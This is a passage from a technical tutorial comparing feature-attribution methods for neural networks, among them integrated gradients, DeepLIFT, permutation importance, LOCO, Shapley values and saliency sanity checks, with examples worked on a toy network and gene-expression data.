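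These scores describe a neighbourhood around the patient's values, so they can differ greatly from the slopes at the values themselves. Smilkov and colleagues judged the method by how sensible its maps looked, but acknowledged that a noisy map might accurately reflect the network. The added noise can also produce impossible inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to samples outside the valid range of the data, and estimates its share at up to 12.6%. For example, a genotype coded as 0, 1 or 2 copies of a DNA variant has no meaningful value of 1.3, so adding noise to a person's genotypes nearly always produces a set that no one could have.

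### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can have a large effect on a network's output even where its gradient is zero, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the output is 1 only because x is high, but the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Many biological effects saturate, for example when an enzyme already works at full speed and more of it makes no difference. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is large enough to move x onto the sloping part of the curve.

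The example network saturates too: at (1, 1) the slope for x1 is 0, although x1 switches the effect of x2 on and off.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replace the slope at one point with an average along a path. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, a reference input to compare the patient with, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's data:

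IG_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The fraction α measures how far along the line the input has moved, and the integral is the average slope along it. For the saturating function with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

### What completeness guarantees

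Integrated gradients always account for the whole change in output. This property is called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores sum to the total change in output along the path because of the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) · ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change, and integrating a single feature's term gives that feature's score. The corners of relu do not affect this result, because the slope is undefined only at isolated points on the path or in ways that do not change the integral.

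Completeness gives the scores the same unit as the output, such as millimetres per month for tumour growth. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving meaning to the scores' size and sign. But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so a rule that assigned the entire change in output to one arbitrary gene would also be complete.

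A complete score also doesn't predict what happens when one feature changes alone. From the baseline (−1, 0), integrated gradients at (1, 1) give roughly 1 to each input of the example network. But resetting either x1 to −1 or x2 to 0 alone removes the full output of 2. The two inputs produce the output jointly, and the scores divide it between them. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they compared, the scores can't match the change in output for every set of removed features unless the model is linear.

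In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, and recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. This check is useful, but the sum can be close even when individual scores are far off. With eight points on the path from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), one at the end of each step, the example network gets scores of 0.75 for x1 and 1.125 for x2. Their sum, 1.875, is only 6% too low. The exact scores are 1.03 and 0.97, so the approximation is 27% too low for x1 and wrongly ranks x2 above x1.

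### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids most of this cost. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network once on the patient's data and once on the baseline, and record every unit's value both times. In the backward pass, they replace each activation's slope by the change in its output divided by the change in its input. They call this the Rescale rule. For a network with one hidden layer, the score is

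DL_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) · Σ_k w_ik · v_k · [φ(z_k) − φ(z_k′)] / (z_k − z_k′)

where z_k and z_k′ are the weighted sums entering hidden unit k for the patient and for the baseline. From the baseline (−1, 0) to the point (1, 1), the first unit's weighted sum goes from −3 to 4 and its output from 0 to 4, a ratio of 4/7. The second unit's sum goes from −3 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/5. The scores are 2 · (3 · 4/7 − 3 · 2/5) = 36/35 for x1 and 4/7 + 2/5 = 34/35 for x2.

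With one hidden layer and a linear output, these scores equal the integrated gradients, because each weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the straight path and the ratio therefore equals the average slope. In deeper networks that rate can vary, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients may give different scores. Ancona and colleagues found the two highly correlated in practice, except in networks that multiply signals together, where DeepLIFT can violate completeness.

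DeepLIFT also loses implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function:

relu(relu(x1) − 1 − relu(x2)) and relu(relu(x1 − 1) − relu(x2))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both.

Shrikumar and colleagues noticed another weakness, which integrated gradients share. When the output is the smaller of two inputs and the baseline is zero, both methods give all the credit to the smaller input, although the output exceeds zero only if both inputs do. Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative amounts flowing into each unit. It averages the effect of adding each amount before and after the other, much as Shapley values do for whole features. In this example, it splits the credit equally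 between the two inputs.

All the methods in this section can score the same prediction, the output of 2 at the point (1, 1):

| Method | Baseline | Backward passes per patient | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | none | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, LRP | zero, implicitly | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.2) | none | about 50 | about 0 | about 2 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 20–300 | 0 | 2 |
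| Integrated gradients | (−1, 0) | 20–300 | 36/35 | 34/35 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (−1, 0) | 1 | 36/35 | 34/35 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Even the slowest gradient-based score is practical to compute for gene-expression data. For 50 patients, integrated gradients with 300 points needs 15,000 backward passes, while altering 20,000 genes one at a time would take a million forward passes.

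A network that predicts a yes-or-no outcome usually ends in a logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. This function also saturates, so Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score rather than the probability. In their example, the logistic function receives the sum of two inputs, with a baseline of zero. An input of 100 contributes 0.5 to the probability if the other input is 0, but only 0.25 if the other is also 100, because the probability can't rise above 1. It contributes 100 to the sum in both cases.

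### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients give x1 a score of 0 from one baseline and slightly more than half the credit from another, and both answers are correct. Suppose again that x1 is a receptor and x2 a hormone, with each level measured relative to the average patient. The baseline (0, 0) is a patient with average levels of both. On the straight path from this baseline to (1, 1), 3·x1 is greater than x2 from the first step, so the switch is on throughout and only the hormone adds to the output. The baseline (−1, 0) is a patient with a low receptor level, in whom the switch is off. It turns on along the path to (1, 1). The slope for x1 is 3 while only the first unit is active (α from 3/7 to 3/5), so the receptor's score is 2 · 3 · 6/35 = 36/35.

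The first pair of scores explains why this tumour grows faster than an average one, and the second explains why it grows faster than one with little receptor. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has an output near zero and represents a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. The network's output is 0 at both baselines here, so the first criterion doesn't help to choose between them. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest a more helpful question: "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

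For gene expression, a baseline of all zeros on the raw scale describes a cell in which no gene is active. No living cell is like this, and the training data contain nothing similar. If the researcher wants to know what distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue, the average expression in healthy samples is a better baseline. The lost protective gene can then receive a large score, because its level of 0 is far below the baseline. If the question is why one patient's tumour grows faster than another's, the average over all patients makes more sense. When the analyst has standardised each gene to have a mean of 0, a baseline of zeros is that average.

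The most common genotype at each position is a natural baseline for genetic data. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025) used it for networks that predicted height from more than half a million DNA variants. Anyone with the common genotype therefore gets a score of exactly 0 for that variant, because x_i − x_i′ is 0. If the rare version makes up 5% of the copies in the population, about 90% of people carry none, so the variant's global score depends on the remaining 10%. Saliency has no baseline and can give everyone a non-zero score.

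DNA sequences, strings of the letters A, C, G and T, have no obvious zero to use as a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequency of each letter, or averaged the scores over several shuffled versions of the sequence. Averaging over many baselines also works for expression data, with real patients as the baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then sum to the output minus the mean output over the baselines. An equal mix of the baselines (0, 0) and (−1, 0) gives x1 a score of 0.51 and x2 a score of 1.49. Koenen and Wright note that this approach, which approximates Shapley values, is slower and needs an informative set of baselines.

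### Averaging absolute scores over patients

For their global ranking, Reynolds and Pan use the usual mean absolute score:

G_j = (1/N) · Σ_i |A_ij|

where A_ij is the score of feature j for person i and N is the number of people. Taking absolute values keeps opposite effects from cancelling, but it does the same for noise.

Suppose each gene's local score varies randomly between patients with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for irrelevant genes and 0.5 for one relevant gene. With 50 patients and independent, normally distributed scores, an irrelevant gene's signed mean usually lies within about 0.14 of zero. Only about 8 of 20,000 irrelevant genes would reach 0.5 in either direction by chance. Averaging the absolute values instead gives an expected score of 0.80 for an irrelevant gene and 0.90 for the relevant one, and roughly 2,500 irrelevant genes would score above 0.90. More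 patients would make these averages more precise, but an irrelevant gene's expected score would still be 0.80.

Signed averages are seldom a workable alternative, and for contribution scores they can fail even in a linear model. In that case, gradient times input for gene j is w_j·x_j, which averages to zero over the patients when the genes are standardised, whether or not gene j matters. Its mean absolute value is proportional to |w_j|, so it separates large weights from small ones.

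Training rarely sets the weight of an irrelevant gene to exactly zero. If 20,000 independent, standardised genes each have a weight of 0.01, their contributions largely cancel within each patient and together typically shift the prediction by about 1.4. But their mean absolute scores add up to about 160, while a gene with a weight of 1 scores 0.8. Taking absolute values breaks completeness, so an analyst who summed the scores over groups of genes would greatly overestimate the influence of large groups.

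A positive global score is therefore weak evidence that a gene matters, even when the score correctly reflects a small weight in the network. It needs to be compared with the scores of features known to be irrelevant. Reynolds and Pan added a shuffled decoy for every real variant, and some decoys reached the top 1% of the ranking under every gradient method they tried.

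## Scores computed by removing or shuffling features

A third way to measure a feature's importance is to remove it and see what changes. Most scores of this kind don't need access to the network's weights or gradients, so they work for any model the analyst can run. But a network trained on 20,000 genes needs 20,000 input values, so the analyst has to replace the removed value with something else. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 removal-based methods and found that three choices define each one: how it removes features, what it measures (such as one prediction or the loss over a dataset), and how it combines the results into a score.

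### Replacing one feature

Feature ablation sets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records the change in output:

A_i(x) = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by x_i′)

"Absent" here means "at the baseline value". The default baseline is zero in Captum, a widely used software library, according to its *Feature Ablation* help page. The analyst doesn't retrain the network or need to know the patients' outcomes.

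At the point (1, 1), the example network f = relu(3·x1 + x2) − relu(3·x1 − x2) has an output of 2. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output to 1, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it to 0, so the ablation scores are 1 and 2. They sum to 3, more than the output, because part of the output depends on both features and both scores include that part in full.

Ablation can also give features too little credit. Suppose either of two genes can drive growth, and the output is the larger of their levels. If both levels are 1, removing either gene alone leaves the output unchanged, so both score 0.

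### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance measures accuracy instead of output. The analyst computes the loss on a set of patients, shuffles one gene's values among them, and computes the loss again:

PI_j = E[L(y, f(x with x_j from another patient))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

Here L is the loss, y is the known outcome, and E is the average over patients. "Absent" means that the gene's value is replaced by another patient's. This shuffling keeps the gene's overall distribution but breaks its link to the outcome, and it can create combinations of values that no real patient has. The network stays fixed, but the calculation needs outcome labels.

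Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, trace the method to Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. They divide the loss after scrambling a feature by the original loss instead of subtracting, so a score of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. The ratio is undefined when the original loss is zero, as it is for the example network when its own outputs serve as the labels.

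The difference still works in that case. Let both inputs be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For a fixed x2, the output equals x2 plus a term that depends on x1 and averages zero. The variance of that term, averaged over x2, is 5/18. Shuffling x1 replaces the term's value with an independent draw. The squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance, so the squared error rises by 5/9. For a fixed x1, reversing the sign of x2 reverses the sign of the output, so the output averages zero, and its variance is 11/18. Shuffling x2 therefore raises the error by 11/9. This is twice the error of always predicting 0, because the network makes large predictions in the wrong direction when x2 is shuffled.

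A gene's score depends on whether the analyst shuffles its values among the training patients or among new ones. If an overfitted network uses a noise gene, shuffling that gene among the training patients raises the loss, because the network has fitted chance patterns in their data. In new patients, the gene's real values are no more informative than shuffled ones, so its expected score is zero if it is independent of the other genes.

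### Retraining without the feature

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, removes the feature before training. (A covariate is another name for a feature.) Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed it as a measure of importance that does not depend on the type of model. The analyst trains one network on all features and another, f₋ⱼ, on all except feature j, then compares their losses on new patients:

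LOCO_j = E[L(y, f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

LOCO trains the network without the feature, so the network can learn to use the remaining features instead. It therefore estimates the feature's predictive value, whereas ablation and permutation measure how much one trained network relies on the feature.

Without x1, the best prediction of the example network's output is x2, with an error of 5/18. Without x2, the best prediction is 0, with an error of 11/18. These scores are exactly half the permutation scores, as they are whenever the features are independent, the loss is squared error, and training finds the best possible predictor.

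LOCO's drawback is its computing time. Scoring 20,000 genes takes 20,001 trainings, or about two weeks at one minute each. Averaging over 50 random seeds would take almost two years. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) avoids this by computing LOCO for a pretrained network that takes the whole training table as an input, so "retraining" without a feature takes a single forward pass.

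Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, propose a shortcut for ordinary networks. They train once, set feature j to its mean in every patient, and estimate how the weights would have adjusted:

Δ_j = the ω that minimises (1/n) · Σ_i [y_i − f(x_i^(j)) − ω · ∇f(x_i^(j))]² + λ·‖ω‖²

In this formula, x_i^(j) is patient i's data with feature j at its mean, ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to the network's weights, and λ sets a penalty that keeps the adjustment small. The analyst adds Δ_j to the trained weights and compares the new loss with the original loss. This replaces each retraining with a linear regression. Gao and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under certain assumptions, but this guarantee is for large samples, so it is little evidence that the error is small with 50 patients.

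### Shapley values

Ablation measures the effect of removing a feature from the full set, while Shapley values average the feature's effect over every possible subset of the other features. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S have the patient's values and the rest are absent. The analyst adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Because the changes depend on the order, a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all p! orders. An equivalent formula sums over sets:

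φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set.

With two features there are only two orders. These are the changes for the example network at (1, 1):

| Baseline | Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x1 first | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | x2 first | 1 | 1 |
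| (−1, 0) | x1 first | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | x2 first | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5) for the baseline (0, 0) and (1, 1) for the baseline (−1, 0). Both pairs add up to the output of 2, so the scores are complete, as they are for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients give x1 a score of 0 for the baseline (0, 0), because the method moves both features together.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values of a model's prediction. They proved that only one way of dividing the output among the features meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features.

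The proof applies only once the analyst has decided what "absent" means, and several definitions are reasonable. The calculation above follows what *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its baseline value. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the output over patients who share the values of the features in S. With thousands of genes, no two patients share even a few exact values, so software usually treats the features as independent and replaces the absent ones with values from a background set of patients. With uniform inputs as the background, the example network's scores are again (0.5, 1.5).

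Shapley values can also divide accuracy, rather than a single prediction, among the features. Here v(S) is the accuracy of the best model that uses only the features in S, so the calculation needs labels and, in principle, a separately trained model for each set. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and X3 affects the outcome, with random noise of variance 1 at each step. The Shapley values for X1, X2 and X3 are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, but LOCO gives 0, 0 and 1, because X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known. Zheng and Raskutti conclude that Shapley values are poorly suited to choosing a minimal set of predictors. A biologist looking for upstream drug targets might prefer Shapley values because they give credit to X1 and X2, although they would also give credit to a gene that merely tracked X3.

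### Estimating Shapley values

For p features, the exact formula requires 2^p sets, which is about a million for 20 features and more than 10^6,000 for 20,000 genes, so in practice programs estimate the scores.

Shapley sampling scores a feature by averaging the change it makes to the network's output over randomly chosen feature orders. From the baseline (−1, 0), x1's change is 0 in one order and 2 in the other, so averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of 0.1. Scoring 20,000 genes for 50 patients, with 100 orders per patient, takes about 100 million forward passes.

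Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It evaluates v(S) for a sample of sets and fits scores so that v(S) is close to v(∅), the output with every feature absent, plus the sum of the scores in S. Each set has the weight

π(S) = (p − 1) / [C(p, |S|) · |S| · (p − |S|)]

where C(p, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The scores must also add up exactly to the full change in output. From the baseline (0, 0), x1 alone produces an output of 0 and x2 alone produces 1, but the scores must total 2. Least squares splits the missing 1 equally, giving 0.5 and 1.5. With every set included, this regression always returns the exact Shapley values.

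The error is harder to judge when only a sample of sets is used, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) calls the estimator "surprisingly difficult to characterize". The version in the software collection RAPIDS uses 2p + 2,048 evaluations per prediction by default. For 20,000 genes that is 42,048, or about two for each unknown score. According to the documentation of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own library, one option keeps only a fixed number of top features, and the default will change to ten. With that setting, at least 19,990 of the 20,000 genes would score exactly zero for each patient.

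Gradient SHAP avoids the growth with p by using gradients. It estimates a quantity that Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call expected gradients:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x_i′) · ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i]

Each draw picks a random baseline x′ from the data and a random point α on the line from x′ to the patient, and the score is the average over draws. "Absent" again means "at a baseline value", but all features move towards the baseline together. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that with a single baseline, the method is a random estimate of integrated gradients.

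Captum's implementation of Gradient SHAP uses five draws by default, which can give a poor estimate. From the baseline (−1, 0), x1 has a non-zero slope on only 6/35 of the path, so all five draws miss that part in 39% of runs and x1 scores 0. With more draws, the average converges to 1.03, the integrated-gradients score, but this limit need not equal the Shapley value. For an equal mix of the baselines (0, 0) and (−1, 0), Gradient SHAP converges to 0.51 for x1, while the Shapley value is 0.75. According to Captum's documentation, the approximation assumes independent features and a linear model.

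The methods compare as follows for n patients, with m standing for the number of random draws or orders:

| Score | "Absent" means | Retraining? | Labels? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | baseline value | no | no | n·p forward passes |
| Permutation | another patient's value | no | yes | n·p forward passes per shuffle |
| LOCO | left out of training | yes | yes | p + 1 trainings |
| Shapley, exact | baseline or background values | no | no | n·2^p evaluations |
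| Shapley sampling | baseline or background values | no | no | about n·p·m evaluations |
| Kernel SHAP | background values | no | no | n·(2p + 2,048) evaluations by default |
| Gradient SHAP | baseline value, approached gradually | no | no | n·m forward and backward passes |

An evaluation takes one forward pass with a single baseline, or one for each background patient.

### Thousands of tiny differences

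Removing one gene out of thousands usually changes a dense network's output very little. Suppose tumour growth is the sum of 20,000 independent, standardised genes, each with a weight of 0.007, plus random noise with a variance of 1. A network that has learned this formula perfectly explains about half the variation in growth, but setting one gene to its mean raises the expected squared error by only 0.007², or about 0.00005.

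To measure that increase, the analyst has to compare errors that are already large. In a typical patient, noise puts the prediction off by about 1, and removing the gene raises or lowers the squared error by about 0.014. With 50 new patients, the average change has a standard error of about 0.002, 40 times the increase being measured. The analyst would need about 320,000 patients for the increase to be twice its standard error. If only 100 genes matter and each has a weight of 0.1, the increase is 0.01 and the standard error with 50 patients is 0.028, so reaching the same ratio still takes about 1,600 patients.

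LOCO adds another source of error, because two networks trained on identical data can easily differ in loss by more than 0.00005. Ablation avoids both problems, since the change in a fixed network's output can be computed exactly. But this change measures only how much the network depends on the gene, not whether the gene improves its accuracy.

One response is to remove genes in groups. Molnar and colleagues recommend grouping features for data such as a smartphone study with 1,821 features, in which the effects of single features were small or non-linear. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) forms the groups from prior knowledge or by clustering. In the example with 20,000 weak genes, removing a group of 200 changes the error as much as removing a single gene with a weight of 0.1. This larger effect is easier to detect, but the laboratory still doesn't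 know which of the 200 genes to test.

### A trainable layer in front of the network

Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, scale all the features at once instead of removing them one by one. They place a layer with one trainable weight per feature between the inputs and the trained network, whose own weights stay frozen. The layer multiplies each feature by its weight:

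x_j′ = relu(w_j) · x_j

All the weights start at 1, so the network initially receives the original data. Training then adjusts only the new weights, to minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty:

loss(f(x′), y) + λ · Σ_j |w_j|

The L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero, while the prediction loss counteracts it for features the network relies on. The final weights are the importance scores. Suwa and colleagues adapted the layer from an earlier version that trains together with the network and starts its weights at 1/p, where p is the number of features. With 20,000 genes, those starting weights would shrink every input to almost zero, and a frozen network could not adjust to compensate.

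For the example network with squared error and λ = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.46 for x1 and 0.90 for x2. Shrinking x1 reduces accuracy less than shrinking x2 because the switch depends mainly on the sign of x1. Each round of training takes one forward and one backward pass per patient, however many features there are. But the layer needs labels, and with 20,000 weights and 50 patients it can overfit, like the network.

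### The example network's scores side by side

The table lists the scores for the example network. Saliency, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, ablation and Shapley values apply to the prediction at (1, 1), and the other scores apply to the network or a set of inputs. If a cell has two numbers, the first is for the baseline (0, 0) and the second is for (−1, 0). A hospital deciding which measurement to drop from a test needs the LOCO score, while a doctor comparing one patient with a reference patient needs a score with a baseline.

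| Score | x1 | x2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson | 75% | 25% | How large are the weights on the feature's paths, ignoring signs? |
| Olden | 0 | 2 | What would the slope be if every hidden unit were on? |
| Mak and Blanning, three patients | 0 | 1.33 | What would the slope be if each hidden unit had its average slope? |
| Mean absolute effect of adding 1, three patients | 0.67 | 1.33 | How much does a rise of 1 change a typical prediction? |
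| Mean absolute slope | 0.5 | 1 | How sensitive is a typical prediction to a tiny change? |
| Saliency | 0 | 2 | How sensitive is this prediction to a tiny change? |
| SmoothGrad | about 0 | about 2 | How sensitive are predictions for similar inputs, on average? |
| Gradient times input, LRP | 0 | 2 | What would the feature contribute if the slope here held all the way from zero? |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0 / 1.03 | 2 / 0.97 | How much does the feature add as all features move together from the baseline? |
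| Ablation | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 | How much does the prediction change if only this feature returns to the baseline? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 | How much does the feature add, averaged over all orders? |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel), from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | Roughly the same question as Shapley values |
| Permutation | 0.56 | 1.22 | How much accuracy does this network lose if the feature's values are scrambled? |
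| LOCO | 0.28 | 0.61 | How much accuracy does the best model lose without the feature? |
| Feature selection layer, λ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.90 | How far can the feature shrink before the loss of accuracy outweighs the penalty? |

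## Whether a score reflects the model it explains

The scores in the table above differ for the same small network, so an analyst needs a way to judge which are faithful, meaning that they reflect the network. Because the correct scores for a large network are unknown, researchers test two properties that faithfulness seems to imply. The scores should change when the network changes, and removing the inputs with the highest scores should change the output more than removing others.

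Both premises need qualifying. A score should stay the same if new weights compute the same function, as in the rescaled networks earlier. Two different functions can also have the same correct score for a particular patient. At (1, 1), for instance, the example network and the linear function 2·x2 both have slopes of 0 and 2. A change in the score is also weak evidence that it is correct. Garson's and Olden's scores respond to almost any change in the weights because they are computed only from the weights, yet both can be badly wrong.

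The second premise fails when one feature can substitute for another, as with the two genes that both got an ablation score of 0 because either could drive growth alone.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the scores before and after. Their largest network was Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They randomised it in 17 steps, from output to input, and measured the rank correlation between the new and original scores along the way.

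Saliency scores changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative slopes during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute scores stayed correlated, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these methods multiply a gradient by the input, and the input stays the same when the weights change.

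The same thing can happen with genes. Suppose two networks have unrelated random slopes u and v, so that they score a patient's gene level x as x·u and x·v. If levels and slopes are normally distributed around zero, the signed scores are uncorrelated, but the logarithms of the absolute scores have a correlation of 0.5, because half of their variance comes from x. The two networks would therefore tend to agree on this patient's top genes although neither has learned anything. Averaging over patients removes most of this agreement if the analyst has standardised the genes. Otherwise, genes with large readings will rank high in almost any network.

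In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Saliency scores again changed substantially. Integrated gradients scores changed mainly in sign, and their maps still showed the shapes of the handwritten digits clearly enough that an analyst could mistake the maps for a real explanation.

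Later work suggests that the weight test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Saliency and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed a version of the test it had failed in 2018.

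The test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a check of fidelity, and *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied it to integrated gradients on a graph-based model of the earth system. The randomised models' scores were always more similar to one another than to the trained model's scores. The spatial pattern of the scores also had almost nothing in common with the inputs, so the inputs don't always dominate integrated gradients.

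### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

In a deletion test, the analyst replaces the top-ranked features with a neutral value, runs the same network again, and records how much its accuracy falls. A large fall counts as evidence that the score identifies features the network relies on. The usual objection is that the altered inputs are unlike the training data, so the network might fail on them whichever features were replaced.

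Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

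Hooker and colleagues also tested a linear model on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They deleted the uninformative features first, as if these had been ranked most important. Accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. They count this against the deletion test, but their formula for the data suggests another reading. All 16 features shared a disturbance, and a well-fitted model uses the uninformative features to cancel it. The model's accuracy did depend on those features, so ranking them first misrepresented the data but not the model.

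*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) cites several studies in which the size of the deleted patches, or the way they were blanked out, significantly affected the results of deletion tests.

### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to deal with unfamiliar inputs:

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
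3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

On three image datasets, deleting the pixels ranked highest by saliency, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared (which averages the squares of the noisy scores) and VarGrad (which takes their variance), did far better than random.

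The objection to ROAR is that it judges a score by the accuracy of a different network. Suppose genes A and B are near copies and the original network uses only A. A faithful score ranks A first, but once A is deleted, a new network learns to use B and accuracy hardly changes. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) suggests that such redundancy may explain its own ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of network and the problem of redundancy. They recommended deleting features at several levels, so that a sharp drop in accuracy would show when the last copy had gone.

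*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the worse-than-random results and traced them largely to the signs of the scores. ROAR deletes the features with the highest signed scores, so features with large negative scores stay in the data. If gene A speeds up growth and gene B slows it, the test removes A and leaves B, which still carries plenty of information about growth.

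Cai and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure and retrained on the top-ranked features alone. Integrated gradients then beat saliency and SmoothGrad on all three small image tasks. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features, but this barely separated the methods. With this procedure on ImageNet, integrated gradients worked reasonably well for ResNet50 but did about as badly as random scores for a Swin transformer, a newer type of network.

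Cai and colleagues suggest cancellation as one explanation and illustrate it with the function (x1 − x2)². On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x1 always equals x2, so both slopes are zero. Both features therefore score 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a score can do better on ROAR without containing any more information about the network. They blurred the maps of scores, which requires neither the network nor the image. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. A blurred map deletes solid patches, which are harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels than scattered gaps are. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 62% when 90% of each image was deleted as scattered random pixels, but 5% when it was deleted as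 one random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' advantage may come from the shape of the deleted area.

Genes have no neighbours on a grid, and ranking them by mean absolute score avoids the problem with signs, but redundancy remains and is severe in expression data. A more basic difficulty is that ROAR is closer to a test of whether a score recovers the informative features than of whether it is faithful to the network. If only x1 is informative, a rule that always ranks x1 first gets the best possible ROAR result, even for a network that ignores x1.

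### What complete scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular scores cannot reliably answer simple questions about a network. A single feature is enough to show why. Take a baseline of 0 and a patient with x = 1:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients and Shapley value | Effect of raising x slightly |
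|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 2·relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| 3·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

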